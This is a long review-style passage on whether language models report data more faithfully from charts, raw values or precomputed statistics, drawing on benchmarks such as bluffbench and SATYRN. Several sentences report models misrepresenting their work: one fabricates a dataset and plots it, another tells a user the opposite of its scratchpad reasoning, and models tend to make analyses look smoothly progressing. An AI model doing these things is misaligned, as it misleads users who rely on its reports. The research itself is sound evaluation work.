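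Printing the values on the plot had a larger and more consistent effect. Across five models, it raised the accuracy of stated means by 8 to 18 points and of minima by 9 to 26 points, compared with the same curve without printed values. The accuracy of maxima rose by up to 31 points, but hardly changed for Llama 3.2 Vision. The models seem to have used the image largely as another place to read digits. In a separate analysis of LLaVA 1.6, most of the attention weight fell on text such as titles and axis labels, and little on the line itself.

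An example from the same model, LLaVA 1.6, shows the risk of replacing the numbers entirely with a plot. The model described an index of agricultural inputs in El Salvador from 2009 to 2018. Given the numbers, it reported the correct peak of 102.48 but placed it in 2018 instead of 2017. Given only the plot and the context, it wrote a shorter answer that put the index at 90.5 in 2009, which does not match the plot, and said the index peaked in 2014, when it had actually dipped.

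Written context made a much larger difference than any plot. Before producing captions for training, the researchers checked captions by hand and found that 49 of 50 were factually correct when the model had background information, compared with only 5 of 50 when it didn't. The background included the mean, maximum and minimum of the series, but also its units, location and long-run statistics. The usual instructions for these captions include a comparison with long-run norms, which a model without that information could only guess. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the computed statistics.

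### Finding and combining values

CaTS-Bench also includes a multiple-choice test of whether a model can find the value for a given date. In one version, each series has only six values. Most models did better with a plot than with text, which is surprising because a text search could solve the task.

| Model | Plot | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.3% | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 46.7% | 57.3% |
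| GPT-5.1 | 58.7% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| InternVL3 38B | 46.7% | 33.3% | 76.0% |

Each percentage is based on 75 questions, so GPT-5.1's 12-point lead with the plot amounts to nine questions. The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary lookups because the researchers discarded questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. The last column still shows that the same combination of text and plot can make one model less accurate and another much more accurate.

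*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests three skills separately with 3,000 questions about synthetic time series. The model must choose the right scale, so that it doesn't mistake a brief spike for a trend, find the right interval, or combine several intervals, for example to determine which day of the week had the most traffic. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing should score about 0.25.

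| Model | Input | Choosing the scale | Finding the interval | Combining intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Values and plot | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Values and plot | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Values and plot | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Values | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | Values | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Analysis tools | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

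All three models that had plots scored higher at finding intervals than at choosing scales, and Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that charts especially help models locate events. The comparison can't establish this, because no model took the test both with and without a plot. DeepSeek-V3, which had no plot, also scored higher at finding intervals, and by a wider margin than any of the three. The way the researchers built the test may also have favoured charts. For many questions, a vision-language model first tried to confirm the answer from a plot, and a person reviewed or discarded the questions where the model clearly disagreed with the answer.

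The model with tools could call functions to select a time window or calculate basic statistics. It scored highest on questions that only required combining intervals, but not on those where it also had to work out which intervals the question meant. Most models did worse when they had to write an answer than when they chose one. GPT-4o got 77% of the multiple-choice questions right but scored 0.67 when it answered in its own words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 78% to 0.60. The two scoring methods differ, so the drop only roughly indicates how much a multiple-choice test overstates a model's ability to write reports.

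### Why the results disagree

*A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on classifying 142 objects from simulated light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. Each model received the same measurements as a plot and as a table. All three did better with the table, by up to 23 percentage points. The models are newer than those in the 2024 studies, but the task is also different because the measurements are irregular and span six colour bands.

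The main comparisons line up as follows:

| Task | Amount of data | Answer | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and parabolas | 20 to 120 shuffled points | Description, scored for one pattern | Chart |
| Fall detection | Over 10,000 values | Label | Chart |
| Training load | 30 values | Label | Neither |
| Captions for time series | 27 values on average | Paragraph | Little difference |
| Light curves | Irregular readings in six colours | Label | Numbers |

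The best-supported explanation is that charts help with shape and numbers help with exact values. Some of the evidence comes from comparisons within a single study, where the models are the same. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rows either didn't help or did harm when a model had to recognise a curve, but they did no harm, and sometimes helped, when it had to name one point. In Daswani and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did better with text when it had to compare the steepness of slopes. The lookup test with six values does not fit this pattern, but it was multiple choice, so a model could pick the right option from a rough reading of the plot.

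The amount of data clearly matters when the text is too long for the prompt or close to its limit. With shorter text, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the task. The training-load table and the fall recordings differ in length by a factor of several hundred, but the tasks also differ, since the table requires comparing averages and the recordings require finding a visible spike. Charts also helped with as few as 20 points when the points were in random order.

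Differences in how the plots were labelled also explain some of the disagreement. When Liu, Liu and Prakash removed the legend or the time markings from their plots, accuracy fell, most sharply when the model could no longer tell which line showed which direction of movement. Li and colleagues' scatterplots had unlabelled axes. A model can count clusters without axis labels, but it would have serious difficulty stating a waiting time in minutes. CaTS-Bench printed the values on its charts, so a model could read them almost as it would read a table.

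The effect of a chart also depends on whether it replaces the numbers or is added to them. In the captioning test, the model still had all the values without the plot, so it could write nearly the same paragraph. Daswani and colleagues replaced the numbers with a plot, which tends to produce larger differences. A small effect from adding a chart is therefore compatible with a large effect from substituting one for the numbers.

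Newer models are much better at arithmetic and at handling long text, which should reduce the advantage of a chart over rows. The light-curve results are consistent with this, but nobody has rerun the 2024 tasks on current models. The models in these comparisons worked without code, except for the tool-using version of GPT-5.4 and the captioning model that wrote programs. When a model uses code, the choice between rows and a chart matters less for exact figures.

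For the two clinics, this evidence favours giving the model numbers rather than a plot when it reports the averages, because there are only twelve waits, they are already grouped by clinic, and a report needs the exact means. A dot plot could still help the model notice and mention the 46-minute wait.

### Counting claims by type of input

No study published in 2026 appears to have given a model the same data once as raw rows and once as a chart, then counted the fabricated claims in the resulting reports. Lin and Tang's comparison with and without charts doesn't test this, because the model drew the charts itself.

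The closest experiment is in *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026), which studies chart descriptions for blind and partially sighted readers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each described 102 charts from the image alone, from text about the chart, from both, and from the image with a statement that the text existed but was unavailable. The text could be a data table, a caption written by a person or a description for screen readers. The 1,224 descriptions contained 17,755 claims, and the models labelled each of their own claims as direct, derived or speculative.

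A program then checked the numbers in the "direct" claims for the 76 charts that had suitable reference data. It accepted a number within 2% or 0.5 of any reference value, whichever margin was larger. Adding the text to the image raised the share of matching numbers by 4.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 for Llama 4 Scout, with no clear change for Gemini. Adding the image to the text made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 or Llama and lowered Gemini's share by 4.8 points.

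Subtracting one change from the other gives an approximate comparison of text alone with the image alone. Text leads by about 4 points for GPT-5.4, 6.5 for Gemini and 7 for Llama, assuming that both comparisons cover the same charts. This is evidence against replacing numbers with a picture when a description has to quote figures. But the comparison is biased towards text, because a model that has the table can copy the reference values exactly. Reading a bar of 98 as 95 is a reasonable estimate, but the program would reject it.

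Across all conditions, 22.5% of the 4,210 numbers matched nothing in the reference data, even though the models had labelled the claims as directly supported. This percentage is not a claim error rate. Some of the unmatched numbers were probably correct, since the prompt's definition of a direct claim included some results calculated from the data, and a matching number can be attached to the wrong category.

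The image had a less consistent effect on claims that went beyond the data. Adding it to the text reduced the share of claims that the models labelled speculative by 8.9 percentage points for Llama and 4.4 for Gemini, but did not reduce it for GPT-5.4. Because the models labelled their own claims, a lower share could mean that they made fewer unsupported claims or that they labelled fewer of them as speculative.

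Relying on recognition scores instead is risky because a model can give the correct label with faulty reasoning. In a study by Ren and colleagues, an astronomer examined the explanations that models gave for correct classifications of light spectra. On average, 26% of these explanations were physically inconsistent or invalid. A test that scored only the labels would count all of these answers as correct, but in a report the faulty reasoning would be part of the text.

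A proper comparison would also have to record how many claims each version of a report contains. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which evaluates captions for time series, shows that a single score can be misleading. The model with the second-highest score for its numerical claims made recognisable ones in only 525 of 2,000 captions, while the top model made them in 1,999. The paper therefore also reports recall, which falls when a caption omits figures it should contain.

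## When a model reports what it expected instead of what the chart shows

A model can misdescribe even a chart that it is able to read. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) describe noticing this while building data analysis agents, which are models that write and run code, at Posit, the company behind the RStudio programming environment. They wanted to confirm that an agent received its own plots as images, so they tested it with mtcars, a dataset of car models that appears in thousands of online examples.

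More powerful cars travel fewer miles per gallon, so a scatterplot of horsepower against fuel economy normally slopes downwards. Before the agent drew the plot, hidden code subtracted each horsepower value from the highest in the dataset. If the highest were 335, a car with 100 horsepower would be plotted at 235. This reversed the correlation without changing its strength, so the points sloped upwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that fuel economy fell as horsepower rose.

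*Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the developers first suspected the agent was not receiving the image. To test this, they had it run code that drew between three and ten points in a random colour, so it could not predict the number or the colour. It correctly reported three cyan points.

### Three kinds of plot

Couch and Altman turned the trick into a benchmark called bluffbench. A model draws a plot, receives the image and describes it. For the altered condition, they made hidden changes to 11 well-known datasets. For the counterintuitive condition, they generated 13 new datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the values contradict. They ran each of these 24 cases three times on each of the three models. A baseline condition uses generic names such as "x" and "y", which give the model little reason to expect any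 particular pattern. Posit (2026) summarises the first results for all three:

| Condition | Data | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Familiar dataset, secretly changed | About 10% or less |
| Counterintuitive | New dataset with suggestive names | 50–65% |
| Baseline | New dataset with generic names | 67–85% |

Bluffbench tests only one pattern per plot, so it does not measure how often the claims in a whole report are wrong. But a failure in the altered condition usually means that the model made a claim the plot contradicts, such as calling a rising trend a falling one. Bluffbench therefore gives more direct evidence of false statements than most of the chart experiments described so far.

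The counterintuitive condition is closer to ordinary work. One dataset gives the weekly study hours and exam scores of 75 students, which are essentially uncorrelated except that students who studied for about 20 to 25 hours scored far higher than everyone else. Couch and Altman quote a response in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified this group but added that "more study time is associated with slightly better scores on average". A grader looking for the unusual group could accept the response even though it also reports the expected trend.

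Wrong descriptions can also read just like correct ones. In their talk, Couch and Altman showed three answers from one model about a plot of tree height against circumference. The answers were so similar in length, wording and tone that a reader without the plot could not have picked out the only one that correctly described the curve as a parabola.

### Expectation rather than eyesight

Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tested whether the models were bad at reading plots. GPT-5.2 described 100% of the baseline plots correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. When the models received only the finished image and did not write the plotting code, they scored 97%, 100% and 87%, respectively.

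Yet none of these models ever reported the downward slope in an altered version of the diamonds dataset, where larger stones cost less. Claude Opus 4.5 described a strong positive relationship between size and price. All three models could recognise simple trends in plots with generic names, so poor vision is an unlikely explanation.

The case is weaker for the models tested in November. A model that scored 67% at baseline misdescribed a third of the plain plots, so some of its failures in the other conditions may have been ordinary misreadings. But misreadings at that rate can't account for a fall to about 10% on familiar data.

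Altman and Couch also ran Gemini 3 Pro, which often made up a dataset and plotted that instead of the one supplied. They did not consider its scores a fair measure of its abilities. In a report, plotting made-up data would be worse than misreading a chart, because the model could describe the chart perfectly and every figure would still be invented.

### Attempts to make the description follow the plot

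Telling a model to look at the plot and set aside what it already knew made little difference, according to Posit. Altman and Couch then tried more elaborate remedies, with these results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Remedy | How it works | Altered data | Counterintuitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | The model first describes only the visual pattern, ignoring the axis labels | No improvement | Rose to 92% |
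| Memo and extended thinking | The model also gets up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning | No improvement | Some improvement |
| Second model | A separate copy, without the conversation, describes the plot for the first | No improvement | Little improvement |

The second model's descriptions were fairly accurate, so the first model did receive the correct information as text. In one case, the second model reported that prices in the altered diamonds data fell as size increased, but the first model still wrote that they rose. Replacing an image with words therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the information. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, by contrast, models restated even false facts almost without error, but they only had to put the facts into sentences.

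Altman and Couch also placed the second model's description at the start of the first model's reply, as if the first model had already written it. This raised the score, mainly because the scorer gave credit for the inserted text, which the first model often went on to contradict. In another attempt, the model wrote in a private scratchpad that the association was positive, then told the user that it was negative.

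Altman and Couch reject ignoring the labels as a general fix, despite the second model's success, because an analyst needs the labels. Without them, a model could report that y rises with x, but not that waits rise with patient numbers, and it couldn't recognise an impossible value. Supplying more context can help. A model told about the change to the diamonds dataset is more likely to describe the plot correctly, but users can only warn it about surprises they already know of.

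### The rise to 73%

Newer models did much better without any of these remedies. Posit lists each model that set a record on the altered datasets, by release date. The last column gives each percentage as a number of responses out of 33, assuming that the test still consisted of 11 datasets with three runs each. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses, which supports that assumption.

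| Model | Released | Correct | Responses out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | March 2026 | 39% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% | 24 |

The overall improvement is far too large to be noise, but Claude Fable 5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by only two responses. Claude Fable 5's score probably understates its ability, because in almost all the cases it failed, a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Gemma 4's result matters to organisations that keep their data in-house, because it is an open-weight model small enough to run on a powerful laptop. It still misdescribed three in five of the altered plots.

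Posit estimates that a human data scientist would score close to 100%. It also warns against reading too much into the newer scores. By default, the test gives the model no system prompt (a product's standing instructions to its model) and only one tool, for drawing plots. The user asks for a plot description in the first message. In a real session, the system prompt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the model may describe a plot after hundreds of exchanges.

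The benchmark and articles about it may also have entered the training data of newer models, so a model might recognise the test and behave differently than in ordinary use. Posit's later work partly eased this concern. Its developers hid similar surprises in longer, more realistic sessions, and current models generally noticed them. The developers also tested the reverse case, where the model itself transformed the data but received a plot of the original relationship. The models reliably pointed out that the transformation seemed to have had no effect.

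A model's instructions may also help. Posit's product, Posit Assistant, has extensive instructions about correctness and sound statistics. On the counterintuitive plots, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in Posit Assistant than in the benchmark's minimal set-up, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same. Posit hasn't determined which part of the prompting was responsible. The earlier failure of simple instructions suggests that the benefit may depend on whether the model is capable enough to follow the instructions.

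### How much error expectation explains

Bluffbench deliberately provokes one kind of mistake, so it can't show how common that mistake is. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, provide an independent estimate. They took 440 questions about published charts, rebuilt each chart in code and drew ten versions with different data. The question stayed essentially the same, but a program recalculated the answer for each version. If a model had answered the original correctly, its answer to a new version could be right, wrong in a new way, or a repetition of the old answer that was now wrong. For the nine proprietary models, the averages were:

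| Source of the charts | Right | Old answer, now wrong | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (conventional charts) | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| CharXiv (scientific figures) | 72.6% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| ChartMuseum (varied designs) | 57.9% | 9.4% | 32.7% |

On the two harder sets, old answers made up about 22% of the errors. The six open-source models repeated an old answer more often, in 14.9% of cases on CharXiv and 15.8% on ChartMuseum.

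Some of these repetitions probably came from memory. In one chart of how people spend their time at different ages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave "watching TV" as the longest-running activity in its category for both versions, and its explanation of the new version fitted the original chart better. But a repeated answer can also be an ordinary misreading, especially when the new chart resembles the original, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim to separate the two. A new wrong answer may also reflect a general expectation unrelated to the original chart. The 22% is therefore only a rough guide to how often expectation causes these errors.

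Work on photographs and drawings gives conflicting results. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the legs of 91 well-known animals in images that showed each animal with an extra leg. Altman and Couch see a parallel with bluffbench, since models counted correctly when a dog had four legs but failed when it had five.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) found the opposite tendency in five small models. The models were shown images of familiar objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry. They were right at least 86% of the time when asked what colour the object in the image was, but only 18% to 56% of the time when asked what colour it usually is, because they tended to name the colour in the image.

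The researchers traced the use of stored knowledge to between 2.5% and 4.8% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. They used only cases where a model had answered both questions correctly. When they switched these heads off, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour shown. At most 7.5% of the answers about the image changed.

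So models do not always favour stored knowledge over what an image shows. In Li and colleagues' test with mismatched scatterplots, models also followed a false image, even when the correct rows were in the prompt. Those plots had unlabelled axes, which gave the models little basis for expecting a particular pattern. Bluffbench's altered plots carry the names of datasets that appear often in training data, and a trend is less obvious than the colour of a whole strawberry. Either difference could explain why models reported what they expected in Bluffbench, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

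### Faults that models fail to notice

Posit released a harder benchmark, bluffbench2, in July 2026 because the original trick no longer worked well on the newest models. The new test is set inside what looks like a normal analysis. The model can run R code, and it first makes a few unrelated tables and plots while the user sends short messages mixed with automatic reminders. It then draws a plot containing a subtle fault that real data might have, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns, mixed units or badly joined tables.

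In one example, a scatter plot shows patients' body mass index against their cholesterol. Some points lie exactly on a straight line because one study site had filled in missing cholesterol values with a formula. An attentive analyst would spot the line, investigate and remove the artificial values.

A model earns a full point if it mentions the fault unprompted and half a point if it does so only after a question such as "What do you see in the plot?" Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 16%. Because of the half points, a score of 16% could mean that a model mentioned 16% of the faults unprompted, 32% only when asked, or some mixture of the two. No OpenAI model scored above 10%.

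No scores appear to have been published for later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the July results may be out of date.

Posit attributes the low scores mainly to weak vision. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about 50 points on the line, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently mentioned them. The final version has about 30. Posit argues that if models tended to leave out oddities, they would have done so in the earlier version too, where the oddity was more obvious. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model might mention an obvious fault and omit a doubtful one. Posit also lists a second cause, a tendency to produce replies that make the analysis appear to progress smoothly.

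Models sometimes added a fitted line with a shaded margin of error without being asked. Altman and Couch (2026), in *AI Newsletter*, compared plots with and without the line. Claude Fable 5 got about a quarter right without a fitted line and none with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. In the cholesterol example, a fitted line could cover the suspicious points. However, the models chose when to add the lines, so the two groups of plots may have differed in other ways. Leaving the lines out would not solve the problem, since both models missed most of the faults without them.

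Whether people notice problems in data also depends on the type of chart and what they are looking for. Correll, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Looks Good To Me*, showed people 20 charts, one of which came from a dataset where a fifth of the values were identical. Only 35% picked out the faulty chart when the data were shown as heavily smoothed density curves, but 85% did with dot plots made of faint, overlapping dots, because the repeated value appeared as one dark dot. *Your AI can’t see gorillas* (2025) recounts an experiment in which students with a specific hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice a gorilla hidden in the data than students who explored freely.

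Checking the data directly for faults cannot yet reliably replace looking at a plot. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) found that models could identify some problems within a single column but were unreliable when a fault involved several columns or the structure of the table. Splitting the work among several agents made the process easier to trace but did not consistently improve the repairs.

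When a model misses a fault, it leaves something out, so its description may contain no false statement about the data. But the report can match the file and still be wrong about the clinic, as with the receptionist's typing error in the first section.

### What this means for reports written from charts

A chart limits invention only if the model describes what the chart shows. Suppose a line chart shows waits at clinic A falling in the months after staff cuts. Most people would expect waits to rise, and a model might write that they did. The report would then contradict the chart, even though the software plotted the data correctly.

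One surprising result can add as many expected errors to a report as all its other claims combined. Suppose a report makes 20 claims. Nineteen describe unremarkable patterns and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, while one describes a surprising pattern and has a 40% chance, which is in line with the first results on counterintuitive plots. The expected number of false claims is 19 × 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.78, and the surprising claim accounts for more than half of it. Newer models score much higher on such plots, so the risk is now smaller, but it still falls on the findings that readers are least able to guess for themselves.

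Models also misread charts that show nothing unexpected. *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark of chart descriptions, reports that models often invent content and misread the heights of bars or the positions of lines, especially when the chart has no printed values. It also found that models struggled to connect what they saw with relevant knowledge of the subject. This makes it harder to suppress all of a model's expectations, because a useful report needs some of the same background knowledge that can lead the model to misstate a trend.

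The second model in Altman and Couch's experiment could be more useful as a checker than as an adviser. It described plots fairly accurately when it had no access to the conversation and ignored the labels. A report generator could get such a description separately, compare it with the finished text and send any disagreement about a trend's direction to a person. The writing model could not then override the description, though two copies of the same model could still misread a chart in the same way.

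## Giving the model computed statistics

A program can calculate statistics from the raw rows, such as the mean and median wait at each clinic, and give them to the model as text instead of a chart. A template, which is a sentence with blanks, may first turn each result into plain English. The model receives these sentences, usually without the rows, and rewrites them as a report. It can copy the figures instead of adding up a column or judging the height of a bar.

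*Decoupling Perception from Description* uses this division of labour to produce training data. Code calculates up to 169 properties of each time series, and a language model puts them into words. The list leaves out causal links because they depend on assumptions that go beyond the observations. The code also skips any statistic that is undefined for a particular series. Both rules would suit a report generator. For example, a clinic with one patient has no meaningful spread of waiting times, so a program that printed one would give the model an invented figure.

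### Choosing statistics for the clinics

Suppose the program calculates only the means. The template "The mean wait at clinic … was … minutes" gives two sentences, with 20 minutes for A and 21 for B. A model that rewrites them faithfully might report that patients waited about as long at A as at B. Even a perfect model would leave out the 46-minute wait, because nothing in its input indicates it.

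A longer list solves this:

| Clinic | Patients | Shortest | Mean | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 46 |
| B | 6 | 19 | 21 | 20.5 | 24 |

The median shows that the typical patient waited less at A, and the maximum shows the long wait. With so few patients, it's even possible to work out from the list that A had only one long wait. The six waits add up to 120 minutes. The shortest and longest add up to 58, and the two middle ones, which average 15, add up to 30. The other two must therefore add up to 32, and since neither can be below 12, neither can be above 20.

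Leaving that reasoning to the model would be unwise, and it wouldn't work for 5,000 patients. A program can count the patients who waited more than 30 minutes and print "one of six". If the report is going to compare the medians, the list should also include the difference of 5.5 minutes so that the model doesn't have to subtract.

### How reliably models rewrite supplied facts

Kochelka and colleagues found that large models rarely add anything unsupported when they only have to put facts into sentences. The largest models reversed the direction of a relation in only 0.4% to 0.8% of outputs, according to the model judge. For the clinics, a reversal would mean writing that A's median was higher than B's. Faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts increased, and no input had more than nine, so a list of 50 statistics may lead to more errors.

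To make training examples for CaTS-Bench, the captioning benchmark, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash each time series with a plot, background information and precomputed statistics, including the mean, maximum and minimum. People then checked about 2,900 of its captions against the data and found more than 98.6% factually correct. Without the precomputed statistics, the same model got about one in ten of its stated means wrong, but hardly any of its maxima. The first result counts whole captions and the second counts stated figures, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that precomputed statistics help most with figures the model would otherwise have to calculate.

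### Turning z-scores into words

In *Representing data in words*, Caut, Rouillard and colleagues (2025) go further and give the model descriptions instead of numbers. Their method, called "wordalisation" by analogy with visualisation, describes one member of a group, such as a footballer, by comparison with the rest.

The comparison uses z-scores. For each measure, the program calculates

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

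where x is the player's value, μ is the group's mean and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. A z-score of 2 means that the player is two standard deviations above average. The program then replaces each score with a word:

| z-score | Word |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | Outstanding |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | Excellent |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Good |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Average |
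| −1.0 to −0.5 | Below average |
| Below −1.0 | Poor |

The footballer Harry Kane had a z-score of 2.041 for goals, so the template describes him as outstanding in goals compared with others in his position. It describes his assists (−0.717) as "below average" and his key passes (−0.474) as "average".

These sentences, the worded description, are the third of the prompt's four parts. The first gives the model a role, in this case a football scout in the UK. The second gives background knowledge as questions and answers, such as what it implies when a forward is good at scoring. The fourth asks for a four-sentence summary and includes examples of descriptions paired with good summaries. Caut and colleagues found these examples essential to the quality of the text.

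The resulting summary of Kane is mostly faithful, but it mentions his "below-average assist and key pass numbers" when the description rated his key passes as average. His z-score for key passes was slightly below zero, so the summary contradicts the description but not the underlying number. The summary also credits him with clinical finishing. He was outstanding in both goals and expected goals, an estimate of how many goals a typical player would score from the same chances. Those ratings show that he had many good chances and scored many goals, but not that he took his chances unusually well.

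Somebody has to decide what each number means, a step Caut and colleagues call the "normative model". A long wait is bad, so the words used for football would have to be reversed. Otherwise the program would describe the 46-minute wait, which has a z-score of about 3 among the twelve patients, as outstanding.

The method also needs a reasonably large group. If the program compared only the two clinics' means, their average would be 20.5 and their standard deviation 0.5, so A would score −1 and B +1. Two different values always get these scores, so a one-minute difference would sound the same as a one-hour difference.

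Because the descriptions avoid specific numbers, a summary written from them has few figures to get wrong, but it also gives the reader less information. "Outstanding" can describe a z-score of 1.6 or one of 4, and a manager who needs the average wait won't find it in the summary.

### The test of wordalisation

Caut and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write about footballers, countries in an international survey and people who had taken a personality test. They used three kinds of prompt, then asked the same model whether each text drew conclusions that the statistical description did not support.

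| What the model received | Texts with unsupported content |
|---|---|
| No data | 91% |
| Statistics as numbers | 50% |
| Worded description | 18% |

The differences are statistically significant, but they don't show how much computed statistics improve on raw rows, because no text in the test came from raw rows. The numbers in the second condition were z-scores that software had already calculated, so the fall from 50% to 18% is a difference between two ways of presenting computed statistics.

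The researchers told the model to answer from its prior knowledge when it had no data, to stop it from declining. The 91% therefore measures how often forced guesses went wrong and is not a natural baseline. A model free to say it had no data might have produced far fewer unsupported texts.

The judge's question probably favoured the worded descriptions too. In the paper, "statistical description" generally refers to the worded version. If the judge used that version as its standard, a model given the worded description only had to repeat its terms, but one given −0.474 had to produce the researchers' label, "average", without being shown it. Text that called the value "below average" could fail, even though that might be a reasonable reading of the z-score. The second condition also left out the background answers and examples in the full prompt, so some of the gain may have come from those.

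The results are also less certain because the same model wrote and judged the texts, and it may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. The percentages are the share of texts with at least one unsupported conclusion, not the share of claims that are unsupported.

Human raters did not confirm the difference. Caut and colleagues recruited 26 people, who gave about 40 ratings for each kind of prompt. Each rater saw a plot of the data beside a single text and judged how faithful, engaging and useful the text was. The model never received the plots. Texts written from numbers and from worded descriptions did not differ significantly in faithfulness (p = 0.77) or usefulness (p = 0.99), though raters found the worded version more engaging (p = 0.04).

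With 40 ratings in each group, a gap as wide as 50% against 18% would usually show up, but a smaller one could easily be missed. The raters also used graded scales, while the judge answered yes or no. The raters were asked separately about hallucinations, the closest match to the judge's question, but the published results cover only the other three qualities.

In another test, a model estimated the original ratings from the finished text. Its estimates were accurate for countries and personality tests but less so for footballers, whose summaries often merged several ratings into one remark. Even when the writing model had received no data, the estimates were better than chance for footballers and countries, though not for the anonymous people who had taken the personality test. The writing model had evidently learned about famous players and countries in training. A clinic's waiting times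 are more like the anonymous test results, so a test on celebrities may make a model look better informed than it would be in an ordinary report.

### Contradicted and unsupported claims counted separately

An older study, *SATYRN* (Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, 2024), provides the count that the wordalisation test lacks. It describes a system from Northwestern University that runs a fixed set of database queries for each type of report. Templates turn the results into sentences such as "Oregon is ranked 4 according to average fire size", and a language model writes the report from those sentences.

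The researchers generated 200 reports on subjects ranging from wildfires to school results and classified more than 3,200 claims by hand. They compared Satyrn with GPT-4 given no data and with GPT-4 using Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that let the model write and run its own code on the data files. They also tested Satyrn with the query results as tables instead of sentences.

| System | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
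|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no data | 47.7% | 10.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 57.0% | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Satyrn tables, Mistral 7B | 54.8% | 31.4% | 13.8% |
| Satyrn tables, Mixtral 8x7B | 62.8% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Satyrn tables, GPT-4 | 83.2% | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| Satyrn sentences, Mistral 7B | 89.1% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Satyrn sentences, Mixtral 8x7B | 86.3% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Satyrn sentences, GPT-4 | 86.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

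Computed statistics almost eliminated contradicted claims. For GPT-4, the share fell from 33.7% with Code Interpreter to 1.1% with Satyrn's sentences. The share of unsupported claims did not fall, and these made up most of the remaining errors. Code Interpreter could also do exact arithmetic, so the gain probably came from fixing the queries in advance instead of letting the model choose and write them.

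Replacing tables with sentences raised the share of supported claims by 34 percentage points for Mistral 7B, the smallest model, and by 3 for GPT-4, the largest. The tables were unusually hard to read, with long computer-generated column names and no units. A table with clear headings such as "Median wait (minutes)" would probably have narrowed the gap. In the test by Eida and colleagues, fewer than half the statements that Llama 3.1 8B inferred from small tables were true. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Mistral 7B's result suggests that a small model can write fairly accurate reports if it doesn't have to do the analysis.

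Some features of the study favoured Satyrn. Satyrn's own queries supplied the reference facts, although the researchers checked disagreements against the data. Code Interpreter could handle only five of the eight subjects, because the other datasets were too large. The unsupported category also included opinions and definitions missing from the prompt, even correct ones. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current model that writes its own queries would presumably contradict the data far less often than GPT-4 did.

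*Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, an earlier account of the system by Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, includes a sample report on poverty in Lake County, Illinois. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the poverty rate fell from 8.74% in 2010 to 6.58% in 2020, a drop of 24.71%. It then credited the fall to "the county's efforts", which appear nowhere in the supplied facts, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only those facts.

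The sample also contains a software error. The query compared Lake County's change with the change in the average for all counties, but the template stated that Lake County's change was greater than "for all other" counties, which would make it the largest. GPT-4 happened to describe the comparison correctly, perhaps because the prompt also gave the average change of 16.69%. A model that copied the template more closely would have repeated the error in every report of this type. Templates therefore need checking too, although a person only has to correct each one once.

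### Letting software propose the comparisons

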